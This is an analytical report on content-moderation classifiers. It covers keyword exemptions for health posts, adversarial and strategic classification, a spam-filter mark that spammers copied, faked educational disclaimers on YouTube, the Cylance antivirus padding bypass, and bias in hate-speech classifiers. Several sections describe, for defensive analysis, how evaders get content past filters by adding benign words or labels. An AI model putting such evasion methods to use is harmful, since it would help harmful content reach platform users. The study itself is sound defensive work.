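| Rule-breaking posts that carry the phrase | Extra rule-breaking posts that get through under a full exemption | Posts sent to reviewers instead | Share of reviewed posts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95 | 2,095 | 95% |
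| 0.21% | about 2,000 | about 4,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 11,500 | 17% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 97,000 | 2% |
| 100% | 950,000 | 952,000 | 0.2% |

A platform that tracked only the share of rule-breaking posts its classifier catches could easily overlook the damage. In the 1% case, that share falls by less than one percentage point, from 95% to 94.05%, but the number of rule-breaking posts missed rises by 19%, from 50,000 to 59,500.

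The exemption stops being worthwhile at 0.21% if a missed post and a wrongful removal are equally bad. That limit falls to 0.021% if a missed post does ten times as much harm as a wrongful removal, and rises to 2.1% if the reverse is true. For email, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) set the penalty for losing a legitimate message at 10, 100 or 1,000 times the penalty for letting spam through. Those ratios would be hard to defend for nudity. Missing a nude picture that somebody posts of themselves may do little harm, but missing an intimate picture of somebody else, posted without consent, does grave harm. A platform could reduce that risk by exempting posts only from the adult nudity rule, but it would then depend on its other classifiers to recognise the images that its separate rules ban.

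Human review leaves up far fewer rule-breaking posts than a full exemption does. In the 1% case, reviewers receive 11,500 posts, of which 2,000 are genuine. If they judge 95% of posts correctly, they save 1,900 genuine posts and leave up 475 rule-breaking ones. At that accuracy, the two numbers become equal only when 4% of rule-breaking posts carry the phrase, nineteen times the share for a full exemption. The platform would then be paying people to look at 40,000 posts a month to save 1,900, and the rule-breaking posts would stay up while they waited for review.

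### Why the share would not stay the same

The share of rule-breaking posts that contain the phrase depends on what evaders do under the current rules, so an exemption can change it. Typing two words takes almost no effort, and evaders have a good reason to do it once those words guarantee that a post stays up. A platform might measure a share of 0.01%, conclude that an exemption is safe, and find a few months later that the exemption has pushed the share past 1%.

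Dalvi and colleagues described this kind of problem as a game called adversarial classification. One player, Classifier, chooses a rule for separating malicious items from innocent ones. The other, Adversary, can alter the malicious items. Adversary loses points for each change and gains points for each item that gets through, so it alters an item only if it can disguise it for fewer points than it would gain. In the simplest of their spam experiments, a spammer lost 1 point for each added word and gained 20 for getting a message through, so the spammer could add up to 20 words without a net loss.

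Dalvi and colleagues ran the game on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages, and all 481 after Adversary added its words. Classifier then responded with a filter designed to account for Adversary's changes. For each message that looked innocent, this filter estimated which spam messages Adversary could have disguised as that message, and counted their probability as evidence of spam. It missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones.

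That recovery depended on generous assumptions. The filter was given the spammer's exact costs, reward and method, while the spammer believed the filter was an ordinary one. Still, the result suggests that a classifier designed to account for padding can do much better than one that isn't. A full exemption rules out any such response, because the platform must leave the post alone however suspicious it looks. It also removes a limit on evasion. In the game, some spam scores so high that disguising it would cost the spammer more than the reward, whereas under an exemption, adding two words is enough to disguise any post.

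In adversarial classification, only the malicious side alters anything. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, studied a broader version in which anyone may adapt to the rule, whether or not they deserve to pass. A player called Jury publishes a classifier, $f$. A player called Contestant sees it and may change the input from $x$ to $y$ at a cost of $c(x,y)$. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant submits

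$$\Delta(x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{y}\,\bigl[f(y)-c(x,y)\bigr]$$

which is the version that gives the best result after subtracting the cost of the change. Moving from rejection to acceptance gains 2, so Contestant makes the change if it costs less than 2. Jury's aim is to give the answer that would have been right for the original input.

Hardt and colleagues open with the example of a school that uses the number of books in a child's home to help decide admissions, because children from homes with many books tend to do well. Parents who know the rule can buy many books that nobody reads. The researchers connect this problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their goal.

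Jury can sometimes solve the problem by setting a higher threshold. Suppose that the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and that parents would buy up to 50 more to secure a place. If the school demands 150, only families who started with at least 100 can qualify. These families may have to buy books they don't need, but the school admits the children it wants. This works only because books cost money. A platform can't solve the problem by demanding more mentions of breast cancer, since an evader can type the phrase as often as a charity can.

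A classifier can rely more heavily on the parts of a post that are hard to change without defeating its purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using rough estimates of how much each change would hurt a spammer. Removing a link to malware, for example, would defeat the purpose of the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the estimates were inaccurate and spammers did only a little gaming. In a post that breaks the nudity rule, the nearest equivalent of the link is the picture, which the evader can't alter much without losing the reason for posting it. The caption is easy to change, and a full exemption would let the post through if the caption contained the exempt word, whatever the picture showed.

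*Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) applies strategic classification to social media posts. In their model, people whose preferred post would be blocked may change it to the closest version that the filter permits. With an ordinary filter, that version is milder, so moderation does some good even when everyone responds strategically. Under a keyword exemption, the closest permitted version is the same post with two words added.

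### When a cheap signal can be trusted

Economists who study costly signalling ask a similar question about when others can rely on a sign that people choose to display. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives an example in which an employer cannot see how productive applicants are, so it pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ units of education and 1 to everyone else. That education costs a less productive worker $y^*$ and a more productive worker $y^*/2$.

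A less productive worker will skip the education if $1>2-y^*$, and a more productive worker will get it if $2-y^*/2>1$. Both conditions hold when $y^*$ is between 1 and 2. Education then separates the two groups perfectly, even though in this example it makes nobody more productive. If education cost nothing, everyone would get it and the employer would learn nothing from it. Spence therefore calls it a critical assumption that the signal costs less for people who have the quality it indicates.

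The words "breast cancer" fail this condition because using them takes a charity and an evader the same effort, which is almost none. If every evader in the worked example used the phrase, only about 1% of the posts containing it would be genuine. That is a theoretical limit, not a forecast, because text may spoil a picture, a caption about cancer may put off the audience an evader wants, and many people who break the rules never think about classifiers. But the exemption would become useless long before every evader used the phrase.

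A later paper on signalling, *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022), explains that honest signals need not burden the sender, because the potential penalty for cheating can keep them honest. By that reasoning, a platform could let everyone use the phrase freely if it reliably punished people who misused it.

A company called Habeas tried this with email. In August 2002 it launched a mark, made up of a haiku and a copyright and trademark notice, that senders could put in the hidden header lines of their messages. The mark was meant to identify the message to spam filters as legitimate, much like an exemption for health posts. Anne Mitchell, the company's chief executive, told Katt (2002), in *As Spam Gets Worse, Seek Solace in Verse*, that an online medical journal could be sure its article on Viagra would reach subscribers. Companies paid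 for the mark, but ordinary users could add it for free, according to The Irish Times' *US attorney looks for poetic justice in fight against spam*.

By default, SpamSieve assumed that any message with the haiku was legitimate, which was a full exemption. SpamAssassin, which adds up points for signs of spam, instead gave these messages a large discount of 8 points, as described in *Check this X-header out* (Skoll, 2004).

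Anybody could copy the haiku, so Habeas relied on the law to make copying expensive. It warned that counterfeiters could face claims of $1 million or more. The Register's *Habeas sues haiku abusers* (2003) reported its first lawsuits in April 2003, about eight months after the launch. Habeas accused one defendant, a licensee, of breaking its licence terms. In a later case, a court awarded Habeas $104,103 against a spammer who had copied the mark. When ClickZ's *Spam Fighter Habeas Wins One* reported the judgment, Habeas had collected $3,876.

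The lawsuits did not deter enough people. In January 2004, SpamSieve's developer wrote in *Habeas* (2004) that spammers had started including the haiku to get past filters, and advised all users to turn off the setting that trusted it. By March, Skoll had seen enough abuse to cut SpamAssassin's 8-point discount to zero. The haiku had been a useful sign of honest mail for about a year and a half.

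Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, provide a way to work out what would deter cheating. They argue that an organisation with nothing but a classifier can only give an easily faked feature less weight or discard it. If the organisation can also check claims and punish false ones, the feature can count again. In the simplest version of their model, people stop faking a feature when

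$$p\,\Delta\geq D$$

Here $p$ is the probability of detection, $\Delta$ is how much worse off the faker is if caught than if the fake succeeds, and $D$ is how much better off faking would leave the person if nobody checked. In one example, a loan applicant can fake an asset statement at a cost of 0.2 or earn a genuine credential at a cost of 0.6, and $\Delta$ is 2. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. If it detects 40%, faking costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

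In the same model, evaders still have a reason to add the phrase when humans review posts that contain it, if the only consequence of detection is removal. An evader whose post would have been removed anyway loses nothing by adding the phrase and gains whenever a reviewer misses the violation, so only perfect detection would remove the incentive. Review limits how many of these posts get through, but it doesn't stop evaders from filling the queue.

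A penalty such as suspending the account can help deter evasion. If reviewers catch 95% of attempts, the evader's loss from the penalty has to be only about 5% as large as the gain from a successful post. If they catch half, the loss has to be as large as the gain. But an evader who can easily open another account may lose very little from a suspension, just as the spammer in the Habeas case had paid less than 4% of the judgment. Penalties also hurt honest users whom reviewers misjudge, and a cancer charity would suffer far more from losing its account than from losing one post. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that an organisation should check just enough to deter faking. They also show that an organisation that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties with little checking.

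### Could a platform keep the exemption quiet, or withdraw it?

An exemption can do more harm than good even if few evaders notice it. In the worked example, this happens once one rule-breaking post in 475 contains the phrase, a level that a small number of people posting in bulk could reach by themselves.

Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, also found users adapting to a filter. They collected about 2 million chat messages from Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, and closely examined 12,612 messages from 94 users whose earlier messages the filter had blocked. These users responded by changing how they wrote and testing what the filter would let through, and they refined their methods over time. Kaushik and Hasan chose these users because they expected them to be informative about evasion, so the study does not show what share of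 all rule-breakers behave like this, and that share may well be small. But a keyword exemption would be easier to exploit than the Roblox filter, because one person could explain it to everyone else in a sentence, without the trial and error the Roblox users needed.

Keeping the exemption secret would slow its spread, but Hardt and colleagues wrote that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. *Adversarial Learning*, by Lowd and Meek, presents efficient methods for learning enough about a linear classifier from its decisions to defeat it, and demonstrates them on spam data. Discovering a full exemption should be easier than estimating a classifier's weights, because adding a single phrase would protect any post from removal or any other action.

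Secrecy can also harm the people an exemption is meant to protect. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, compared a published classifier with a hidden one whose rule people had to infer from other people's results. The resulting increase in the classifier's errors, which they call the "price of opacity", can be large even when people's guesses are nearly right. People change their applications just enough to pass what they think is the cutoff, so a slightly wrong guess can leave many of them on the wrong side of the real one.

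Hiding a classifier's rule can lead it to reject qualified applicants whom a published rule would have accepted. In an experiment with loan data, hiding the rule disproportionately harmed people with few social connections. Secrecy does sometimes improve a classifier's accuracy, but a secret keyword exemption seems likely to favour evaders over ordinary users. An evader who posts every day would have many chances to discover the exemption by watching which posts stay up. Someone who shares a picture of cancer symptoms once a year, without naming the disease, would have no way of knowing that adding two words could have kept it up.

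The most practical defence of an exemption is that the platform could withdraw it if people abused it. Monitoring would take fairly little work. In the worked example, a random sample of 500 posts with the phrase would contain about 5 rule-breaking posts if the share were 0.01%, and about 87 if it had reached the balance point of 0.21%. Reviewers could notice that difference in a day or two, provided they sampled posts still on the platform.

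Withdrawing the exemption would not undo all its effects. People would already have seen the posts that got through, and a classifier that kept learning during the exemption might have learned the wrong things. After spammers began copying the Habeas haiku, guenther warned developers of the email program Evolution about this second problem in *SA rules adjustment*. A filter that accepts spam because of the haiku, and then treats it as legitimate when learning, becomes worse at telling spam from legitimate mail. guenther proposed cancelling SpamAssassin's discount for the haiku and hiding the haiku from the part of the filter that learned from past mail.

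A reply dated 29 January 2004 opposed hiding the haiku from the filter. So many spammers were using it that it had become a good sign of spam, and the filter would benefit from learning this. If honest senders became the main users again, the filter would learn that too. The advice was sensible for catching spam but bad for honest senders who still used the haiku, which had once helped their messages through and now counted against them.

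Dalvi and colleagues observed a similar cycle when they let Classifier and Adversary take repeated turns. Adversary padded its spam with the words most typical of legitimate mail, and switched to others once retraining had made those words useless. After the original words disappeared from spam, retraining led the filter to treat them as signs of legitimate mail again, and Adversary went back to using them. The words' weights kept rising and falling, and the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. If a platform repeatedly granted and withdrew an exemption for "breast cancer" while retraining its classifier, the phrase's weight could swing in the same way. Genuine health posts would then be less likely to be removed than before in some months and more likely in others, even if people kept writing the same things.

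## Where have bad actors exploited exceptions for education or health?

Meta reported that people misuse the names of cancers to evade its systems, but gave no examples. Public examples come mostly from YouTube, where people have put educational labels and disclaimers on nude videos and Nazi propaganda. YouTube's exception for educational material depends on context rather than keywords, so an uploader who fakes an educational purpose still has to get past a check of whether the purpose is real. Any fake that gets past this check would also get through under a rule that accepted the label without checking it.

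### What YouTube accepts as context

YouTube may leave up a video that would otherwise break its rules if the video has educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context. Without such an exception, the rules would affect many people who study or oppose the banned material. YouTube's June 2019 ban on videos that promote or glorify Nazi ideology also affected a reporter who documents extremism and a professor who taught about Hitler, according to Techdirt's *The Impossibility Of Content Moderation* (2019).

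YouTube tells uploaders that it decides on exceptions case by case. It first checks whether a video breaks a rule, and then whether the video contains enough context to qualify for an exception. Most exceptions go to videos that give basic facts about what they show, condemn or rebut it, or discourage viewers from imitating it. Surgery footage with open wounds is more likely to qualify if the video explains what the operation is and why it is being done, and less likely if the title presents the footage as shocking. A stock warning not to try something at home may not be enough unless the uploader also explains what harm could result.

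The context can be in a video's picture, sound, title or description. YouTube may disregard context in tags, comments or the channel's description, because viewers don't always see those. For the riskiest subjects, including hate speech, graphic violence, suicide and self-harm, it requires context in the video or audio itself, where viewers are most likely to notice it, even when another website embeds the video.

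YouTube says these requirements help viewers understand the context, but they also make that context a little harder to fake. A tag is quick to type and hidden from viewers, whereas an on-screen explanation takes some editing and may get in the way of what the audience came for. YouTube's older post *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content* adds that, for the riskiest subjects, viewers must be able to tell that the creator does not aim to promote the banned material. A documentary about the Second World War may include speeches by Nazi leaders if it gives historical context and does not aim to support their views.

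YouTube does not list this stricter requirement for nudity, so a title or description can help a health video qualify. For example, YouTube's *Nudity & Sexual Content Policy* allows a documentary about breast cancer to show nude breasts, but prohibits taking clips from the same documentary out of context for sexual gratification. The documentary and the clips could contain identical frames, and a title that mentioned breast cancer would be accurate for both. A classifier that checked only the frames, or only for the phrase "breast cancer", could not tell them apart.

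When YouTube decides whether to remove a sexual video or restrict it to adults, it considers whether breasts are the focal point, whether the language is lewd, and whether the sexual imagery is brief or prolonged. An uploader can't fake these features as easily as a title.

YouTube also makes exceptions for videos in the public interest, such as campaign speeches and parliamentary proceedings. It loosened these exceptions in December 2024, allowing up to half of such a video to break the rules instead of a quarter, according to Observador's *Youtube enfraquece moderação de conteúdos devido a "interesse público"* (2025), a Portuguese summary of reporting by The New York Times.

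Uploaders could exploit a limit of this kind by padding videos with permitted material. If the limit applies to running time, a video with ten minutes of banned material used to need thirty minutes of permitted material to stay within it, and now needs only ten. Gröndahl and colleagues criticised hate speech classifiers for a similar mistake, measuring how much of a text is hateful instead of whether it contains any hate speech. However, YouTube still has to accept that the video serves the public interest, and Observador reports no case of anyone exploiting the limit.

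### Nude yoga with a health disclaimer

Dodgson (December 2020) reported in *People are uploading 'naked yoga' videos to YouTube* that at least 20 videos of naked women practising yoga had appeared on the site in two months. The channels described the videos as educational, and one had 13 million views. Another opened with a disclaimer that it was for health, fitness and education, and that YouTube had no need to act against it.

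Most or all of the footage seems to have come from other people. A real yoga school in New York, whose name one channel had taken, told Dodgson that it did not use YouTube and that somebody had stolen its videos. Those videos showed real classes, but many others under the same label contained almost no instruction and used yoga as an excuse for nudity. Some of the preview images came from pornographic films. Somebody judging a stolen class by its content alone could reasonably have called it educational.

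This case resembles the abuse Meta reported, because the uploaders claimed a health purpose for nudity. It is good evidence that people thought such a claim would help them, but much weaker evidence that it did. Dodgson wrote only that the channels "seem to" get around the rules this way, and the article contains no reply from YouTube. The company may have accepted the labels, its classifiers may have given the videos low scores, or it may not have checked them yet.

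### Nazi propaganda labelled as education

The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *For Educational Purposes Only* provides better evidence that false labels can survive a review. The institute, an Australian organisation that monitors hate on social media, described three YouTube videos that glorified Hitler and the Nazis but were presented as educational.

All three videos opened with disclaimers. One set a still picture of Hitler to a recording of a speech, with rousing music and English subtitles. Its opening text denied any intent to glorify Nazism, and its description condemned Nazism and fascism. Another showed film of a Hitler speech over electronic music, after a notice condemning all forms of hate. The third, the most elaborate imitation of a lesson, showed Nazi leaders in front of the Eiffel Tower, with the image pulsing in time to the music. A text box discussed the psychological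 purpose of controlling Paris, and the description promised critical analysis of propaganda.

The disclaimers appeared on screen, where YouTube requires context for hate speech. The uploaders had also put educational claims in titles or descriptions, as the company's guidance suggests. The Online Hate Prevention Institute concluded that the videos appeared to respond directly to that guidance. The match is close, although nobody has shown that the uploaders read it. By the time the institute wrote, YouTube had published more detail about what qualifies for an exception. *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025) reports that the company expanded the criteria in several policies in December 2025, including those on nudity and hate speech. Clearer criteria make it easier for honest teachers to qualify, but also for evaders to imitate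 qualifying videos.

The institute relied heavily on the comments to work out what the videos were for. On the video with the still picture, a comment calling Hitler the "Man who tried to save the world" had 395 upvotes. Many comments on the filmed speech contained a symbol of the SS, the Nazi paramilitary organisation. The uploader had marked that video as a repost, and one commenter urged others to download it while they could. The institute inferred that YouTube had removed an earlier version, which is likely but unconfirmed.

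Comments are better evidence of who watches a video than of why someone posted it, since a serious documentary can also attract Nazi sympathisers. The uploader's own behaviour is better evidence of motive. The uploader of the Eiffel Tower video liked a viewer's joke about feeling "the education through my veins", which alluded to the pretence of an educational purpose. Requiring on-screen context deters evaders only if it spoils the video for their audience, and this audience treated the disclaimers as part of the fun.

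Before the article appeared, the Online Hate Prevention Institute met YouTube's public policy department and flagged the videos. YouTube reviewed them and replied that they did not break its rules. The article is undated but probably appeared in June 2026. The institute lists it just above a post about comments made between April and June of that year, in what appears to be a newest-first list. The article was an exhibit at an Australian public inquiry on 1 July, according to the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion's *Hearing Day 3* (2026).

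YouTube later reversed its decision, telling the Online Hate Prevention Institute on 9 July 2026 that it had removed the material after further examination. The removal makes the original finding hard to defend. It also came two days after a YouTube executive was questioned at the inquiry about a different video, so public attention may have prompted the removal after the institute's private report had failed to do so.

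Human reviewers and outside critics can read the same rule differently, as they did with that other video. In it, four men suggested that a man badly wounded in the Bondi Beach shooting was an actor with fake blood. Kohn (2026) reported in *Content platforms grilled over online antisemitism* that the inquiry's lawyer called the video a clear breach of YouTube's rules. The executive replied that the company's review teams had found no violation. She said YouTube removes videos that deny an attack happened or hurt anyone, but not those that question the motives behind it.

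Kohn also described a TikTok post that a human moderator allowed after AI moderation had judged it antisemitic. TikTok removed it only after an Australian watchdog, the Dor Foundation, raised the alarm. Neither post carried an educational label, but both are relevant to the idea of sending posts with a sensitive phrase to human reviewers instead of exempting them. The worked example in the previous section assumed that reviewers judge 95% of such posts correctly, but they will probably do worse on posts designed to look permitted.

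### A trusted game in an antivirus program

A case from computer security comes closer to a keyword exemption, because the developers had built the exception into the software. In 2019 the antivirus product CylancePROTECT used a neural network to judge whether files were malicious. According to SC Media, its programmers had set the software to treat certain files from a video game as safe, perhaps because it had been wrongly flagging them. Researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found that adding text from the game to malicious files could make them look safe too. One malicious file's score rose from −852 to +999 on a scale from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign).

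The weakness also affected other files. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from the CERT Coordination Center, which tracks software flaws, cites a reported success rate of about 85% on the malicious files tested. Cylance measured 50% in its own tests.

As with a keyword exemption, the software relied on a feature that usually came with harmless material but that anyone could copy. The text did not change what the malware did, and the victim would never read it, so this is a purer case of benign padding than harmless words added to a social media post. But the published results come from tests by researchers and by Cylance, so they show that attackers could have used the method, not whether any did.

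Cylance issued a patch three days after the researchers published their findings. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company considered the problem fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the specific text the researchers had used, but thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" still allow similar tricks. It advised security companies to keep using other detection methods alongside machine learning. Similarly, removing one trusted phrase from a content classifier could end one form of abuse, but evaders could still look for another.

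### How common is the abuse?

The YouTube cases involve three Nazi videos and at most a few dozen yoga videos. A campaigning organisation and a journalist chose them because they were striking, and were unlikely to see fakes that YouTube had already caught. The cases show that people fake educational purposes and that some fakes stay up, but not what share of educational labels are false or how often a false one works.

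The figures that platforms and monitoring groups made public in 2025 and 2026 mostly measure something else. Observador reports that YouTube removed more than 190,000 videos for offensive or abusive content in the first quarter of 2025, a total that doesn't distinguish videos with a faked purpose from the rest. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *OHPI Royal Commission evidence shows infrastructural failure to manage online hate* (2026) gives the share of posts that platforms removed after the institute reported them as antisemitic or extremist:

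| Platform | Items reported | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | more than 400 | 64% |
| Facebook | 950 | 54% |
| X | 1,700 | 24% |
| Reddit | more than 1,000 | 17% |

These percentages depend on which posts an organisation reports. CyberWell, an Israeli group that also monitors antisemitism, put TikTok's removal rate at 88.8%, according to Kohn. A reported post may stay up because the platform believed a false claim about its purpose, but the platform may also have ignored the report or decided that the post broke no rule.

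Andre Oboler, chief executive of the Online Hate Prevention Institute, told the inquiry that platforms "seem to give it a free pass" when hateful posts include political discussion. If so, political language protects some hateful posts in the same way that an educational label protected the Nazi videos. But this was Oboler's impression, and the institute's summary of his testimony includes no count of such posts. Political posts are also harder to judge than a Hitler speech with a disclaimer, because people often sincerely disagree about whether a political statement is hateful.

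Platforms would need more detailed records to measure how often people fake a purpose to qualify for an exception. Kohn reported that Meta told the inquiry it does not sort hateful posts into specific types such as antisemitism. TikTok does not publish how common rule-breaking posts are. YouTube already decides exceptions case by case, so it could recheck a random sample of the videos it has allowed to estimate the share of exceptions that a more careful review would overturn.

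## Why are genuine health posts removed, and who bears the cost?

People who disguise rule-breaking posts as cancer education make it harder for real educators to keep their posts up. The more often medical words appear in rule-breaking posts, the less a classifier can rely on them to recognise genuine health posts. But classifiers would misjudge health posts even if nobody tried to mislead them, because such posts are rare and a classifier can get most of them wrong while still doing well on average.

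### How a good average hides a bad result

When Meta explained the error over the Brazilian picture in 2021, it said that its model might be less accurate on breast cancer posts because it had so few to learn from. This effect can be large. Suppose a platform trains a classifier on 10,000 pictures that show nudity, of which 9,900 break the rules and 100 are permitted health posts. A program that flags all 10,000 is right 99% of the time, even though it wrongly flags every health post.

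Suppose the program learned to let through any picture with medical words on it. That would save 80 of the 100 health posts, but it would also let through the 1% of rule-breaking pictures that carry such words.

| What the program does | Health posts wrongly removed | Rule-breaking posts missed | Total mistakes | Total if each health post counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every nude picture | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
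| Lets through pictures with medical words | 20 | 99 | 119 | 299 |

Training to minimize mistakes will select the first program. (Real training uses a smoother measure than a count of mistakes, but the same trade-off applies.) It would select the second only if fewer than 80 rule-breaking pictures carried medical words. Evaders can therefore cause charities' posts to be removed even if none of their own get through.

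Giving each health post ten times the weight reverses the result, as the last column shows. The platform would then accept 99 missed violations to save 80 health posts. Someone at the company has to judge whether that is a good trade, and they are also making that judgment if they leave the weights equal.

Giving health posts extra weight in training doesn't make them more varied, however. A set of 100 health posts may include only a few drawings, mastectomy scars or Portuguese captions, and a classifier trained repeatedly on the same few pictures may learn little about others of the same kind. New examples help more, and Meta promised in 2021 to sample more training data and improve its image analysis.

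Testing can miss the problem for the same reason. Meta wrote in 2021 that it typically launches automated removals only when they are at least as accurate as human reviewers. It did not say whether it checks this separately for small groups of posts. In the example, reviewers who judged every health post correctly but missed 2% of the rule-breaking posts would make 198 mistakes. The program that removes every health post would make 100, so it would pass Meta's test.

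A platform that wants to measure its error rate on health posts has to search for those posts specifically, because a random sample would contain too few. A random sample of 2,000 pictures from the example would contain about 20 health posts. If the classifier got 4 of those wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%.

### How a word becomes a false warning sign

Medical words can also count against a post, though the clearest evidence of this effect involves the names of identity groups. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) studied a classifier for toxic comments, meaning ones rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

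The cause was the training data, nearly 128,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, because people often used it as an insult. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 comments are toxic. At those rates, "gay" appears in 500 comments, of which 300 are toxic. A program that looked only at this word would give any comment containing it a 60% chance of being toxic, six times the overall rate.

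Dixon and colleagues measured the bias by putting different identity words into the same templates, which produced about 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic. A classifier without this bias would make errors at the same rate for every identity word.

*HateCheck*, by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), covers more kinds of mistake. It consists of 3,728 short texts in 29 groups, each of which tests one ability. Eleven groups contain harmless texts that resemble hate speech, such as sentences that quote a hateful statement to condemn it. Röttger and colleagues tried the texts on two research models and two commercial services, including Google's Perspective.

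Perspective correctly classified 90% of the hateful texts but only 48% of the harmless ones. It was right about only 16% of the sentences that quoted a hateful statement to condemn it. Both research models also misjudged more than half of the harmless texts. Röttger and colleagues wrote these texts to be difficult, so the figures don't show how often the models went wrong on ordinary posts. The figures are also old, and current language models interpret such sentences much better. But any classifier that learns from examples can still wrongly treat a word as a warning sign if the word appears mostly in harmful examples.

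The same thing could happen to "breast" in a classifier for nudity, or to the name of a drug in a classifier for drug sales. Nobody outside Meta can check whether it has. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has collected removals that fit this explanation. *Prescription Drugs in Pregnancy and Childbirth* (Pinsof and York, 2026), EFF's submission to the Oversight Board, describes a health policy strategist's post on Meta's Threads about mifepristone and misoprostol, two drugs used for abortion. The strategist explained how to store the pills and how long they last, and recommended a website that helps people find them. Meta removed the post under a rule against buying, selling or exchanging prescription drugs.

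A classifier that reacts to drug names could have caused that removal, but a human reviewer could have made the same decision. The post also told readers where to find help getting the pills, which is closer to the subject of the rule than storage advice is.

### Adding examples instead of hiding the word

Dixon and colleagues corrected the imbalance by adding text that contained the identity words. They took it from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were not toxic, and added enough to make each word roughly as common in the non-toxic examples as in the toxic ones. In the invented example, this would take about 2,600 new comments containing "gay". The word would then appear in 3% of each group, so its presence would no longer be evidence for or against toxicity.

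The differences in false positive rates between words shrank by more than a quarter, while accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed. Adding the same amount of randomly chosen text did not help, so the improvement came from the words in the new examples, not from more data.

Hiding the words from the classifier would have removed these differences completely, but it would also have removed information the classifier needed, since some insults are insulting only because of the group they name. Dixon and colleagues' correction kept the words, so the classifier could still learn what they meant in combination with others.

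Adding only permitted examples of "breast cancer" to the training data would be risky, because the classifier could learn to treat the phrase as strong evidence against a violation, which evaders could exploit. The training data also needs rule-breaking posts that contain the phrase. The most informative examples are matched pairs of permitted and rule-breaking posts that are as similar as possible except for what makes one a violation.

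Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) tested this idea on film reviews in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid people to turn positive reviews into negative ones, and the reverse, with as few changes as possible. Classifiers trained on the original reviews had learned some false associations, such as that "horror" indicates a negative review. One neural network correctly classified 79% of the original reviews but only 56% of the edited ones, little better than guessing. Classifiers trained on both versions did well on both. An edited review of a horror film still contains "horror", so the word appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, and the classifier has to rely on the words that changed.

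Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2021) used similar edits to train hate speech classifiers in *Learning from the Worst*. Over four rounds, trained annotators wrote texts to fool a model and slightly altered many of them, often so that the correct label changed. The researchers retrained the model on both the original and altered texts. About 15,000 of the 40,000 texts were altered versions. Models from the later rounds were harder to fool and did better on HateCheck.

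Both studies used text, but a platform could also build pairs of pictures. One might show a close-up of dimpled skin with "breast cancer" written above it, and the other a sexual pose with the same words. Because the phrase appears in both, it can't lower the score on its own. A classifier that can combine evidence may still learn to use the phrase when a close-up might otherwise be hard to interpret, and to ignore it beside a sexual pose.

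Such pairs are slow to make because someone has to find or edit each one and apply the rules correctly. They also cover only the differences their makers thought of. A classifier trained on sexual poses with a cancer caption may not recognise a clip cut from a real medical documentary.

### What health organisations reported in 2026

In an open letter to Rebecca Stimson, Meta's director of public policy, Breast Cancer Now wrote that Meta had deleted or hidden the charity's own posts and those of its supporters and other breast cancer charities. It asked Meta to meet with it, to stop deleting or hiding educational nudity or labelling it as sensitive, and to lift restrictions on the profiles of people who share it. By 17 November 2026, 1,964 people had signed the letter.

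The charity asked Meta to enforce its nudity policy "sensibly", not to ignore it or exempt a phrase. Its second request is still demanding, because Meta would have to recognise educational nudity almost without error, even when someone passes off other nudity as educational. The letter gives no count of affected posts, so it can't show how often Meta mistakes educational nudity for a violation. It does show why charities keep using pictures. About two thirds of breast cancers are found because people check themselves, and the campaign page describes a woman named Sarah who was diagnosed after she noticed that her inverted nipple resembled an illustration on one of the charity's posters.

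The evidence of earlier errors is firmer. Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) concerns fifteen posts that the company removed under its nudity rule. Meta acknowledged its mistake after the Oversight Board raised the posts with the company.

CensHERship, a British campaign against the censorship of women's health content, has tried to measure the problem with surveys. According to *'임신·자궁'이 민감한 단어?"…SNS 검열로 여성건강 정보 막혀* (김, 2026), the BBC reported the campaign's latest results on 15 October 2026. Nearly 200 people took part, including content creators, healthcare providers, health brands, charities and educators, and 96% said that platforms had restricted their content. The restrictions included removals, "sensitive content" screens and shadowbanning, in which a platform shows a post to fewer people without telling its author.

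The 96% does not mean that platforms restrict almost everyone who posts about women's health. For an earlier survey, CensHERship used an open online form titled *Have you experienced women's health and sexual wellbeing content being censored on social media*, and asked people to share it so that the campaign could collect as many examples as possible. People who had lost posts had the most reason to answer. If the campaign recruited in a similar way in 2026, the result was likely to be close to 100% whatever the true rate. The Irish Examiner had published a figure of 95% from the campaign's previous report.

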